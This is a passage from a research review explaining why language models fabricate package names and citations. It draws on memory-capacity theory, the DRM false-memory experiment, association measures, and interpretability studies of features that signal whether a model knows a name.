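In a second experiment, Guo and Li fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognize 10,000 ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. They made false ISBNs by combining a real prefix with random digits and a correct check digit. In one run the model stored about 3.4 bits per ISBN. Even with ideal use of those bits, it would accept about 9% of the false ISBNs. The ISBN runs came about as close to the theoretical limit as runs on random 13-digit numbers, so the model's earlier training gave it no measurable advantage.

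Giving real strings more weight in training made the models accept more false ones. Guo and Li therefore recommend emphasizing the rejection of false strings. However, both experiments trained models to classify strings, and neither tested what the models would write.

The largest models may have fewer gaps in memory. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark, and that many of the remaining errors came from failures to recall facts they had encoded. This is the paper's main challenge to explanations based on storage, but it does not refute Guo and Li, whose ideal model also recognizes every real fact. A limited memory affects how many false facts the model also accepts, so a test that uses only real facts cannot detect it.

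### Why the same false names should return

*Telescoping Filter* (2021) and *Support Optimality and Adaptive Cuckoo Filters* (2021) both note that an ordinary filter that wrongly accepts a string once will accept it every time. This happens because the filter's stored data do not change between queries. An error rate of 1 in 1,024 is the chance that a randomly chosen false string belongs to the accepted set, not the chance that a string already accepted will be accepted again.

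A language model's weights also stay fixed between conversations, so the same reasoning suggests that it should make mistakes on the same strings each time. This is an inference from Guo and Li's theorem; they do not draw it themselves or discuss repeated runs. It is weaker for language models than for filters because a model's judgement depends on the prompt as well as the weights, as Jung and Gonen's tests showed, and because random sampling can lead a model to write another of the names in the accepted set. The theory therefore predicts that a model will draw its false names from a fairly stable pool, but not how often each name will appear.

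Research on filters also suggests, by analogy, that each correction to a model's list of names may take up some of its limited memory. *Bloom Filters, Adaptivity, and the Dictionary Problem* (2017) proves that no small filter can guarantee a low error rate on repeated queries, even if it learns of every mistake immediately, but that a filter that can consult a larger store elsewhere can. Looking up a name in a registry, like consulting that store, does not take up the model's own memory.

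### Why memory alone cannot explain shared names

The theorem estimates how many false names a model accepts but not which ones. Guo and Li's analysis treats all strings as interchangeable, so `tide-reader` is no more likely to be accepted than a random string of the same length. Real names have more structure than random strings. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, revise the singleton theory for cases where some unseen statements are more plausible than others. If each plausible statement has a 50% chance of being true, a model that guesses among them should produce one true statement for every false one. They also note that guesses from this plausible group recur more often in repeated samples than guesses from the much larger set of less plausible ones.

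If models were equally likely to accept every false name, their lists would also have very little in common. Two models that each accepted a random 1 in 1,024 of the false names would have lists with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.0005, but Churilov measured an average of 0.219. Random, independent errors would produce that much overlap only if each model accepted about 36% of the plausible false names, which corresponds to less than 1.5 bits of memory per real name. Even then, only about 15 of the 2,282 distinct names in Churilov's data would appear on all five lists, but 104 did. Some false names must therefore be more likely than others in all five models, whether because the models answered the same prompts or because of how those names are built.

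## Testing whether association supplies the name

Association is one possible reason separately trained models accept the same false names. If the words of a request strongly suggest a name, models that have learned similar associations may all write it, whether or not it exists. Psychologists have studied a related error in people since 1959, using an experiment in which many participants remember the same word that was never presented.

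### The word missing from the list

In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) experiment, participants study a list of words such as bed, rest, awake, tired and dream. Every word relates to "sleep", which is not on the list and which psychologists call the lure. In a recall test, participants write down the words they remember, and many include the lure. In a recognition test, they look at another set of words and mark each one as old or new, and many mark the lure as old.

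Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott established the modern version in 1995. Their participants recalled the lure 40% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another. In a later recognition test, they accepted lures about as often as words they had studied.

*Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* (Coane, McBride and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research that followed. People are highly confident about the lure, and often say they remember details of studying it rather than just knowing it was there. Four or five related words can be enough to produce the effect, which can last for weeks or months. Researchers have reproduced it in many languages, including Portuguese and Japanese.

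Warning people about the lure before they study the list makes false memories less common but does not eliminate them. Telling a model to cite only real papers is a similar warning. All ten models in Naser's audit received such an instruction and still fabricated citations, but the audit had no comparison group without the instruction, so it cannot show how much the warning helped.

### Why the error is predictable

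James Deese, who ran the original experiment in 1959, wanted to predict which absent words people would recall. He found that people were more likely to recall a lure when the words on the list brought it to mind more strongly.

Psychologists measure this strength with free-association tests, in which they give people a word and ask for the first other word that comes to mind. If 40 out of 100 people answer "sleep" to "bed", the strength from "bed" to "sleep" is 0.40. A list's backward associative strength is the average strength from each of its words to the lure, here "sleep". It doesn't count how often "sleep" brings "bed" to mind. Coane and colleagues describe backward associative strength as the best predictor of false recall and the second-best predictor of false recognition.

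Two people who have never met will both remember "sleep" in this experiment because they learned similar associations from a shared language. Models from different companies also learn from similar text, so the same mechanism could produce the package names that all five of Churilov's models invented. If so, an investigator should be able to predict a false name from the words of the request before running the model.

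### Activation or gist

Psychologists disagree about why people remember the lure. According to activation-monitoring theory, reading "bed" automatically activates related words in memory, including "sleep". After 15 such words, "sleep" is highly active. The person then has to work out whether the word came from the list or from their own thoughts. This is called source monitoring, and a false memory occurs when it fails.

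According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store two records of the list, one of the exact words and one of the gist, or general meaning. The lure matches the gist, which lasts longer than the memory of the exact words.

The theories make different predictions about several kinds of list.

| Situation | Activation with failed monitoring | Memory for gist |
|---|---|---|
| The words strongly suggest the lure but share no clear theme | Many false memories | Few |
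| The words share a clear theme but only weakly suggest the lure | Few | Many |
| The test takes place weeks later | No clear prediction that false memories outlast true ones | False memories outlast true ones |

Each theory has some support. People still produce lures when they study the list with divided attention or without trying to memorize it, which suggests that activation is automatic. Lists with a more coherent theme produce more false memories, and false memories sometimes outlast true ones, as fuzzy-trace theory predicts. In early studies, lists of associated words produced more false memories than lists drawn from one category, such as fruits. But the associated words were also more strongly linked to the lure, and the difference disappeared when one group of researchers matched the lists for the strength of that link. Coane and colleagues conclude that no theory easily explains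 all the results.

Neither of these theories easily explains false memories of meaningless strings or abstract images, which have no prior associations and little gist. A third family, called global matching models, can. In these models, a person compares the test item with everything in memory and adds up the similarities, so a new item feels familiar if it shares features with many old ones. This is relevant to an invented package name such as `tide-reader`, because the whole name may never have appeared in a language model's training data, but both of its parts probably appeared many times.

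### Models that can see the list

Researchers have run the DRM experiment on language models by putting the list in the prompt. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 12 word lists, then asked about 168 words one at a time. They repeated the test with 30 variations of the wording. In an earlier study with the same lists, people accepted 70% of the lures.

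In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4.1 with eight lists of 15 words each, and repeated it on two small open models. The table shows how often each model wrongly marked a word as old.

| Model | Study | Lures accepted | Other unseen words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | de Langis and colleagues | 20.2% | 0% |
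| Gemma 2 27B | de Langis and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | de Langis and colleagues | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | de Langis and colleagues | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | de Langis and colleagues | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | de Langis and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Cao and colleagues | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Cao and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Cao and colleagues | 0% | 0% |

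Most of these models rarely accepted the lures, and the larger open ones almost never did. Qwen2 7B accepted nearly a third of the lures, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so it was simply bad at the task.

GPT-4.1 accepted lures about twice as often as other unseen words, which Cao and colleagues interpret as a human-like effect. The effect is much weaker than in people, who accept lures about as often as studied words. GPT-4.1 accepted every studied word but accepted lures much less often. With only eight study lists, one or two difficult lures could account for most of the difference between lures and other unseen words. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told the model to act as a participant in a memory experiment. The lists are well known, and a model that recognized them might imitate the human error or avoid it.

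GPT-4.1 made far more mistakes when the false items were new combinations of familiar parts. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues gave it pairs of invented object names and invented locations, then tested it on the true pairs and on false ones made by recombining them. They varied how many partners each name had. The model accepted 16.9% of the false pairs when every name had one partner and 52.5% when each had 20. It recognized at least 97% of the true pairs at both extremes, so it had not just forgotten them.

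The design has too few false pairs at the top of that range. Each level used 20 objects and 20 locations, which allow 400 combinations. If every object has 20 partners, all 400 are true and no false pairs are left. With 12 partners each, 240 are true, which leaves only 160 combinations for the 240 false pairs the design called for. Some false pairs must have come from other levels, or been true pairs with the wrong label, so the 52.5% may be misleading. The general trend is more credible, because the rise began at three partners, where there were enough false pairs. People show the same trend. In a 1983 experiment that Cao and colleagues cite, false acceptances rose from 9% with one partner to 22% with four.

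Recombined pairs resemble `tide-reader` more closely than "sleep" does. If the result carries over to package names, models should most readily accept invented names whose parts appear in many real ones. For example, "reader" would be a riskier ending than one that only one package uses.

### Similarity in an embedding space

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) argue that false memories follow from the way models represent meaning. They converted the words from 24 DRM lists with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. They counted a test word as remembered if its similarity to the studied words exceeded 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match.

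By that rule, 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%) counted as remembered. Barman and colleagues compare this with a human rate of about 55% and stress that they adjusted nothing to produce the match. However, 55% is the rate at which Roediger and McDermott's participants recalled the lure. The embedding test is closer to recognition, for which the human rate was higher.

The match also depends on the threshold. The researchers chose 0.82 because no unrelated word exceeded it, which is a reasonable rule that does not refer to the human result. But it makes the threshold depend on whichever unrelated word happened to be most similar to a list. The paper gives the similarities of four lures:

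| Lure | Similarity to the list | Accepted at 0.81 | Accepted at 0.82 | Accepted at 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rough | 0.819 | yes | no | no |
| sleep | 0.821 | yes | yes | no |
| needle | 0.830 | yes | yes | no |
| sweet | 0.835 | yes | yes | no |

If the other 20 lures have similar values, changing the threshold by 0.02 could move the rate from well above the human figure to well below it. Studied words have a similarity of exactly 1 because the test compares them with themselves. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore accept every studied word and reject all four of these lures, so the false memories in this test come from choosing a lower threshold.

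The result shows that lures are closer to the list than unrelated words are, at every threshold in a wide range. This must be true for the association account to hold, but the embedding model did not generate any text, and a similarity test cannot show which of several nearby names a language model would produce.

### Why reading a list differs from having learned it

All of these experiments test memory for a list that the model has just read. A model that fabricates a package name is drawing on its weights, which were set during training, months earlier. When the list is in the prompt, the model's attention mechanism can compare the test word directly with each word on the list. When a user asks for a package that reads tide tables, the prompt contains no list of packages, and the weights hold an incomplete record of the registry.

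Near-perfect performance on the DRM experiment is therefore not evidence against the idea that fabrications come from association, and human-like errors would not have been strong evidence for it. A closer replication would train a model on the word lists and then test it without them in the prompt.

The lures also differ from many fabricated identifiers. "Sleep" is a real word, and the participant's only mistake is thinking it was on the list. The closest equivalent is a model citing a real paper for something the paper does not contain. Niimi suggests that models mix the details of famous papers with similar titles, which is a related kind of error. An invented package name is less similar, since the whole name may not appear anywhere in the training text.

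### Finding the words that trigger a false name

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, studied associations in the weights. They define the association between some words s in a prompt and some words o in the answer as:

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o in the answer | s in the prompt) / P(o in the answer)]

The words in s must keep their order but do not have to be next to each other. If a model writes a false name in 1 of 1,000 answers overall, but in 1 of 10 when the prompt contains certain words, the ratio is 100. This ratio is similar to Deese's measure of how strongly a list suggests a lure, but it uses a language model instead of people taking a free-association test.

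In one of their examples, the researchers gave OLMo-7B, an open model, a prompt describing a successful singer born in New York whose name began with "El". Elvis Crespo fits that description, but the model named Elton John, who was born in England. The model became more likely to name Elton John when the researchers added that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*. He wrote songs for the film, so the association had an effect even though the added sentence gave no reason to choose him. This result is more consistent with activation by particular words than with memory for gist.

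Sun and colleagues also explain why common associations might dominate. In a simplified model of training, two factors limit the size of an update to an association: how often the triggering words occur and how far the language model's predictions are from the real frequencies. An association triggered by rare words therefore receives only small updates, even if the predictions are badly wrong.

To find what triggers a particular false answer, they randomly replaced words in the prompt and recorded which original words remained when the answer reappeared. They then kept the half of the prompt that this search had identified, filled in the rest with other text, and measured how often the false answer returned. The table compares these results with those of the best standard method for finding influential words.

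| Model | False output | Returned with the words from their search | Returned with the words from the best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Package imports | 47.5% | 34.0% |
| Llama 70B | References | 30.1% | 14.7% |
| OLMo-7B | Package imports | 39.7% | 33.5% |
| OLMo-7B | References | 48.4% | 27.4% |

In these tests, half of the prompt was often enough to bring back the same false package or reference. Part of the method's advantage is built in, because it searched for words that make the answer return and the test measured whether the answer returned.

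The return rate also has a weakness as evidence of a trigger, because the denominator in Ψ is the same for a given false name whichever words the researcher tests. The search therefore finds the words that the name most often follows, and a default such as Elena Vasquez could score well with almost any words. To tell a trigger from a default, an investigator should also measure how often the name appears when the supposed trigger is absent.

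Sun and colleagues compared these return rates for OLMo with its training data, which is public. They measured what share of the documents containing the trigger also contained the false answer, and report that the two measures agree. The association account depends on this kind of link between training text and output, although two phrases can appear in the same long document without being closely related.

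### A false citation as a lure

Sun and colleagues give an example of a false citation that works much like a DRM lure. They asked GPT-4o to summarize a paper and gave it only the paper's address on arXiv, a website for preprints. The number in the address showed that the paper dated from October 2014. GPT-4o identified it as "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous paper on training neural networks, which has a different address.

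The researchers traced the error to fragments of the address, including "arxiv", "pdf" and "141". They then replaced the rest of the prompt with random characters in one test and with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon in another. They also varied the final digits of the address. In all four published answers, GPT-4o still named Adam.

The association is partly correct. Adam appeared in December 2014, so its address also begins with "141". The fragments correspond to the words on the list, Adam is the lure, and the remaining digits should have exposed the mistake.

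If the cues act independently, Sun and colleagues' formula takes the probability of a name in ordinary answers and multiplies it by one factor for each cue. The invented values below show how the lure can become more probable than the correct name.

| | Adam | The paper at the address |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in ordinary answers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Factor for a preprint address | 20 | 20 |
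| Factor for "141" | 50 | 50 |
| Factor for the remaining digits | 1 | 1,000 |
| Resulting probability | 10% | 1% |

The digits are strong evidence for the correct paper, but Adam starts out 10,000 times as likely. Sun and colleagues simplify their comparison by assuming that the true and false answers are equally common initially. Here, that assumption would make the correct paper much more likely than Adam and hide the main reason for the error. Assuming independence is also unrealistic, because "arxiv" and "141" often occur together, so multiplying both factors counts some of the same evidence twice.

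The remaining digits have a factor of 1 for Adam because this imaginary model has not learned that they rule it out. If it had, the factor would be close to zero and so would Adam's probability, which corresponds to successful monitoring in the human experiment. More training on the correct paper could also strengthen its link to those digits. If the link became 20 times as strong, the correct paper would reach 20% and overtake Adam.

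The example also explains why the same false citation could recur across different prompts. Any address from late 2014 contains the trigger, so many users asking about different papers could receive the same wrong title. However, Sun and colleagues chose Adam as an illustration, and they note that other well-known papers from earlier years may also appear in the answers.

### Watching a famous name take over

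In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) examined small models to find when a wrong association becomes dominant. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, their method finds the words that best match the model's internal activity just before it answers. The method then changes the part of the prompt that most supports one of these words and measures how much the probability of another falls. The result is a map of which ideas support which answers.

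In one test, the prompt used the word "bank" and mentioned a river. At layer 15 of a small Qwen model, the most prominent words were about rivers and water. At layers 23 and 27, words about money had replaced them, and the model gave the financial meaning.

Their example with a person's name is closer to fabrication. The prompt described Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist. In the final layer, the map centred on Elon Musk, and the model gave Musk a much higher probability than Ganor. Like Adam, Musk is a real and famous answer that fits some of the cues. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the error to descriptions such as "founded multiple tech companies" occurring more often with Musk in training text. They did not measure those frequencies, and the shared first name may have been enough to cause the error.

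They also calculated how much of a model's activity matched the correct meaning and how much matched the competing one. The more the final layer favoured the correct meaning, the less often the models made mistakes (correlation −0.863). This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the final layer directly determines the output, so a model whose final layer strongly favours the wrong meaning has almost produced the wrong answer already. A measurement from an earlier layer would be a better test of whether the shift causes the error.

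The method also requires the researcher to know the correct and competing answers in advance. The models had between 135 million and 1 billion weights, far fewer than commercial systems have, so the same pattern might not appear in larger models.

### Changing an association through training

The best causal evidence comes from *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which studies questions that a model answers wrongly despite having the relevant knowledge. In one example, the model had to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician who had recorded for Warner Bros. and had not been associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, but the correct answer was Stewart, because both men had recorded for Warner Bros. and Clapton had been associated with the All-Stars.

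Tong and colleagues suggest that each phrase in a question favours a candidate according to how often the two occurred together in training. They express the competition between the right answer r and the wrong answer w as:

P(r | question) / P(w | question) ∝ [P(r) / P(w)] × [P(question | r) / P(question | w)]

The first ratio on the right compares how prominent the candidates are overall in the training text, and the second compares how strongly each is associated with the question's wording. Either can lead the model to a wrong answer. Strictly, the probabilities in the formula refer to the internal associations that lead to each answer, and the formula assumes that the model has the knowledge it needs.

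Researchers tested the idea on questions about scientists, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each question, they replaced the model's internal representation of one phrase, such as the name of an award, with an average one. On questions the model had answered wrongly, this changed its relative preference between the two names by an average of 0.453 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.6 per token. The same replacement for an unrelated phrase of the same length changed it by only 0.037.

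The associations also worked in the opposite direction. When the researchers asked the model to describe the scientist linked to a phrase, it used that phrase in 41% of its descriptions, compared with 8% of its descriptions of the other scientist. The figures were similar for questions that the model had answered correctly (39% and 7%), so finding a strong association does not prove that it caused an error. Errors seem to depend on the balance between associations. Pairs of phrases pointed to different answers in 19.3% of cases when the model was wrong and 13.7% when it was right.

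To test cause and effect, Tong and colleagues trained three small models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. Each person appeared in 40 training sentences. At the lowest setting, two of a person's sentences mentioned one institution and two mentioned another. At the highest, 28 mentioned the first institution and two mentioned the second, and the institutions were swapped for the other person in the pair.

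The test prompts gave biographies of both people and mentioned an institution they had in common, so the institution was no reason to prefer either person. The researchers measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the person who had been linked with that institution in training.

| Model | Shift with equal exposure | Shift with the most unequal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.028 | 0.232 |
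| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.013 | 0.564 |

The shift tended to grow with exposure in all nine runs (three per model), although it was small for Llama. The researchers changed only how often the facts appeared, so the experiment shows that frequency in training can create a misleading association. It does not show that the association makes a model invent a name, because the prompt supplied both candidates. A change in preference may also be too small to alter the answer.

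Removing a misleading phrase sometimes reversed the error. In one question, the phrase "received an honorary doctorate" led the model to rank Peter Higgs above Stephen Hawking, the right answer. Without the phrase, it ranked Hawking first. When the researchers removed the most influential phrase from a question the model had answered correctly, the model became unsure instead of switching to the other name. Tong and colleagues trained a classifier on these patterns. Given a wrong answer and a right one to questions within the model's knowledge, the classifier would rank the wrong one as more suspicious about 91% of the time.

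### What would refute the account

Association explains errors such as Adam and Musk reasonably well, but it fits some findings less well. The name Elena Vasquez appeared in answers to many different prompts, which suggests that it is a default that needs little cue from the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company, but their false package names overlapped little, which also suggests that shared associations are not the only cause.

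The account would be more convincing if it could predict false names in advance, as Deese's measure does for words. A researcher could collect several hundred plausible but unregistered package names and use OLMo 3's public training data to measure how strongly the words of each request are associated with the parts of each name. The researcher would then run the model, see which names it writes, and test whether the associations improve on a prediction based only on how common the parts are. If they don't, the account is wrong about how the request affects the choice of name.

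Rewording the request would help show whether a name depends on particular words or on the request's general meaning. If the model recommends `tide-reader` to someone who mentions harbour timetables, a researcher could describe the same task without the words "harbour" and "timetable". The model should then produce the name less often if it depends on those words, and about as often if it depends on the general meaning. Removing the word "tide" would be a poor test because the model may simply be copying that word from the request into the name.

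The most direct test would be to adapt the DRM experiment to training. A researcher could invent a small registry with names such as `tide-parser`, `tide-plot` and `ocean-reader`, and train copies of a model on different numbers of documents about them, none containing `tide-reader`. Control copies would be trained on the same amount of text about packages with unrelated names. If association supplies the name, copies trained on more documents about the related names should produce `tide-reader` more often, and this should hold for models from several companies. If they produce it no more often than the control copies do, this explanation of recombined names is wrong.

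## Reading whether the model recognises a name

Association can make a false name likely, but a model could still decline to answer. In the human experiments, people avoid the error when they correctly identify where a memory came from (source monitoring), and language models have a partly similar safeguard. Their internal activity differs between names they can recall facts about and names they cannot, and this difference affects whether they answer or refuse. Most of the research, however, concerns names in the user's question, whereas the model usually writes a fabricated identifier itself.

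### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers to hold them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to break this list into simpler parts. If x is the list for one token, the autoencoder computes:

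a(x) = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

SAE(x) = a(x) W_dec + b_dec

The top line turns x into a much longer list, a(x). The function JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The bottom line then tries to rebuild x from the few values that remain. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimize:

loss = ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ × (number of non-zero values in a(x))

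The squared term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the λ term penalizes using many values at once.

Each row of W_dec is a direction, or feature, and the matching value in a(x) is its activity. The autoencoder therefore describes x as a fixed offset plus a few features, each multiplied by its activity. On the last token of "Michael Jordan", for instance, the active features might stand for basketball, for surnames, and for names that the model can recall facts about. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it. They can then test it by steering, which means adding the feature's direction d to x with some strength α while the model runs:

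x_new = x + α d

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete statements about them. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that lucky guesses will have put some names in the wrong group.

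They then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. The score for an unknown-name feature is:

s = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

An unknown-name feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.8. The score for a known-name feature is the share of known names it is active on minus the share of unknown ones. To find features that work for names in general, the researchers computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each feature by its lowest score. A feature that detected only obscure basketball players would rank low because it would score badly on songs. The researchers also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

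The best features were in the middle layers. In the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights (2B), scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in the 9B version and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. As a check, they tested the features on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were more active on these titles and the known-name features less active.

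In the published examples, the unknown-name feature responds to near misses such as "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Many of the false package names that Churilov's models share are also near misses, so a feature like this could help catch them. But the examples are only illustrations, without a success rate for near misses.

"Unknown" here means unknown to the model, whether or not the thing exists. The names in the main dataset came from Wikidata, so the unknown ones were mostly real but obscure. An unknown-name feature should therefore respond to both an obscure real package and an invented one.

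### Steering towards refusal or invention

Ferrando and colleagues found the features using autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2, which has only been through pretraining, but the features also affected the chat version. They asked the 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown names, and it refused some of them without steering. When they added the unknown-name feature, it refused almost all of them, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented facts about him when they added the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

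The added signal was about twice as large as the model's entire normal activity at that point, so these results show that the feature can control refusal, but not that it does so at its usual strength. The researchers got better evidence by altering the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that ordinary refusals depend on the signal the model normally produces along that direction.

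The features also influence how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. In Gemma 2, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the position where the model will write its answer. Two later heads attended more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for a known name, and adding the known-name feature increased it. Wrongly marking a name as unknown might therefore stop a model from retrieving a fact stored in its weights.

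Asking a model whether it knows a name is a poor substitute for reading these features. Ferrando and colleagues asked "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, city or song, and required a yes or no answer. The 2B model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only slightly.

### Refusal by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated part of the model with 30 million features, then mapped which features strengthened or weakened others on a particular prompt. In one prompt, they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, and its reply was an apology that it could not find a record of him. Without the chat format, the model continued a sentence about Batkin's sport with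 "Pickleball".

Their map suggests that the chat model refuses by default. Features that are active in almost any chat prompt switch on a group of "can't answer" features, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. If the name is familiar, features that stand for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group. This happened when the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, and the model answered "Basketball".

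Interventions supported most of this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make it refuse to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose the cases they published from these successes.

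### Recognizing Karpathy without knowing his papers

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their team who is less well known than Karpathy, it declined to name one.

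| Person in the question | Was the name familiar? | Did the model know the answer? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | yes | yes | correct sport |
| Michael Batkin | no | no | refusal |
| Josh Batson | no | no | refusal |
| Andrej Karpathy | yes | apparently not | a paper by other people |

For Jordan, Batkin and Batson, familiarity and knowledge go together, so we can't tell from those cases which one prevents a refusal. In the Karpathy case, the model recognised the name but lacked the knowledge to answer. Several of the features that suppressed refusal for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and again inhibited the "can't answer" group. When the researchers reduced these features enough, the model refused.

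The user asked about Karpathy's papers, but the safeguard depends on whether the model recognises his name, so it did not trigger a refusal. The model then had to write some title, and Karpathy's association with deep learning made a famous one likely. Because the model's weights stay fixed, his name should suppress refusal each time someone asks. This could help a false citation recur, although the recognition features do not determine which title the model writes.

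The model may also have been able to recall one of Karpathy's papers but given the more famous title instead. Asking for his papers in several other ways would help to show whether the knowledge was missing.

Models could make the same mistake with packages. When a request mentions the Ember web framework, the familiar name might suppress refusal and lead the model to present `@ember/service` as something to install. This is only a hypothesis, because Lindsey and colleagues traced questions about people, not requests for packages.

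### Familiarity without accuracy

Two studies from July 2026 measure how far recognizing a name can diverge from being right about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 fabricated ones. Brzezinka asked each model who or what the name referred to and recorded the model's activity on the last token of the question, before it began to answer.

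One of the measures is how concentrated the activity is among the individual units, or neurons, of a layer. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, then:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

concentration = Σᵢ pᵢ²

The concentration is 1 if one neuron has all the activity and 0.001 if 1,000 neurons share it equally. Brzezinka also measured the entropy of the same shares, which rises as the activity spreads out. Neither measure needs training.

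Researchers measure how well such a measure separates two groups of names with the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a random name from one group scores higher than a random name from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The better of the two measures separated famous from fabricated names with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every group and at every model size. Brzezinka counted a difference in either direction as success, so the result shows that the activity differs but does not establish that famous names always produce more concentrated activity.

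Accuracy followed a very different pattern, as the table shows for athletes. A model passed the test for a famous athlete only if all five sampled answers were correct. The strict judge rejected any answer with an error, while the lenient judge accepted answers that had the right identity and sport and no major invented achievements.

| Bielik model | AUC, famous vs fabricated | Famous athletes passed, strict (of 42) | Famous athletes passed, lenient (of 42) |
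|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 19 | 33 |

The strict column is probably too harsh, because the judge could fail an answer just for reaching the length limit. The smallest model distinguished famous names almost as well as the largest, but it gave far fewer correct answers about them by either standard. The four models together refused only twice in 2,520 answers, even though two-thirds of the questions were about obscure or made-up athletes.

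It was much harder to predict which answers about famous athletes would be wrong. Brzezinka trained a probe to do this, using a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. Where there were enough right and wrong answers to compare, its AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 with no consistent pattern. Ferrando and colleagues had also searched an older 2B Gemma chat model for a feature that predicts wrong answers, and the best one they found reached 0.73. It was active on text about undisclosed facts, such as the cause of a fire that was still under investigation.

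For work on identifiers, the comparison between obscure and fabricated names matters most. For athletes, its AUC was only 0.70 to 0.82, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for famous against obscure names. Even the lower figures are somewhat inflated, because Brzezinka reported the best layer for each model. When the labels in the main comparison were shuffled, the best layer still reached about 0.70 or more in one run out of 20, so the smallest model's 0.70 may be no better than chance. These signals show whether a name is famous much better than they show whether it is real, so a model that abstained whenever a package name was unfamiliar would also leave out many real packages.

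### What makes familiarity a matter of degree

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) extended the work to 12 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The new dataset had 240 fabricated names and 1,200 real Polish names, with the real names divided into ten groups by Wikipedia page views. Brzezinka trained a probe on each model to separate the most viewed names from the fabricated ones, then tested whether the probe's score rose with page views among the real names.

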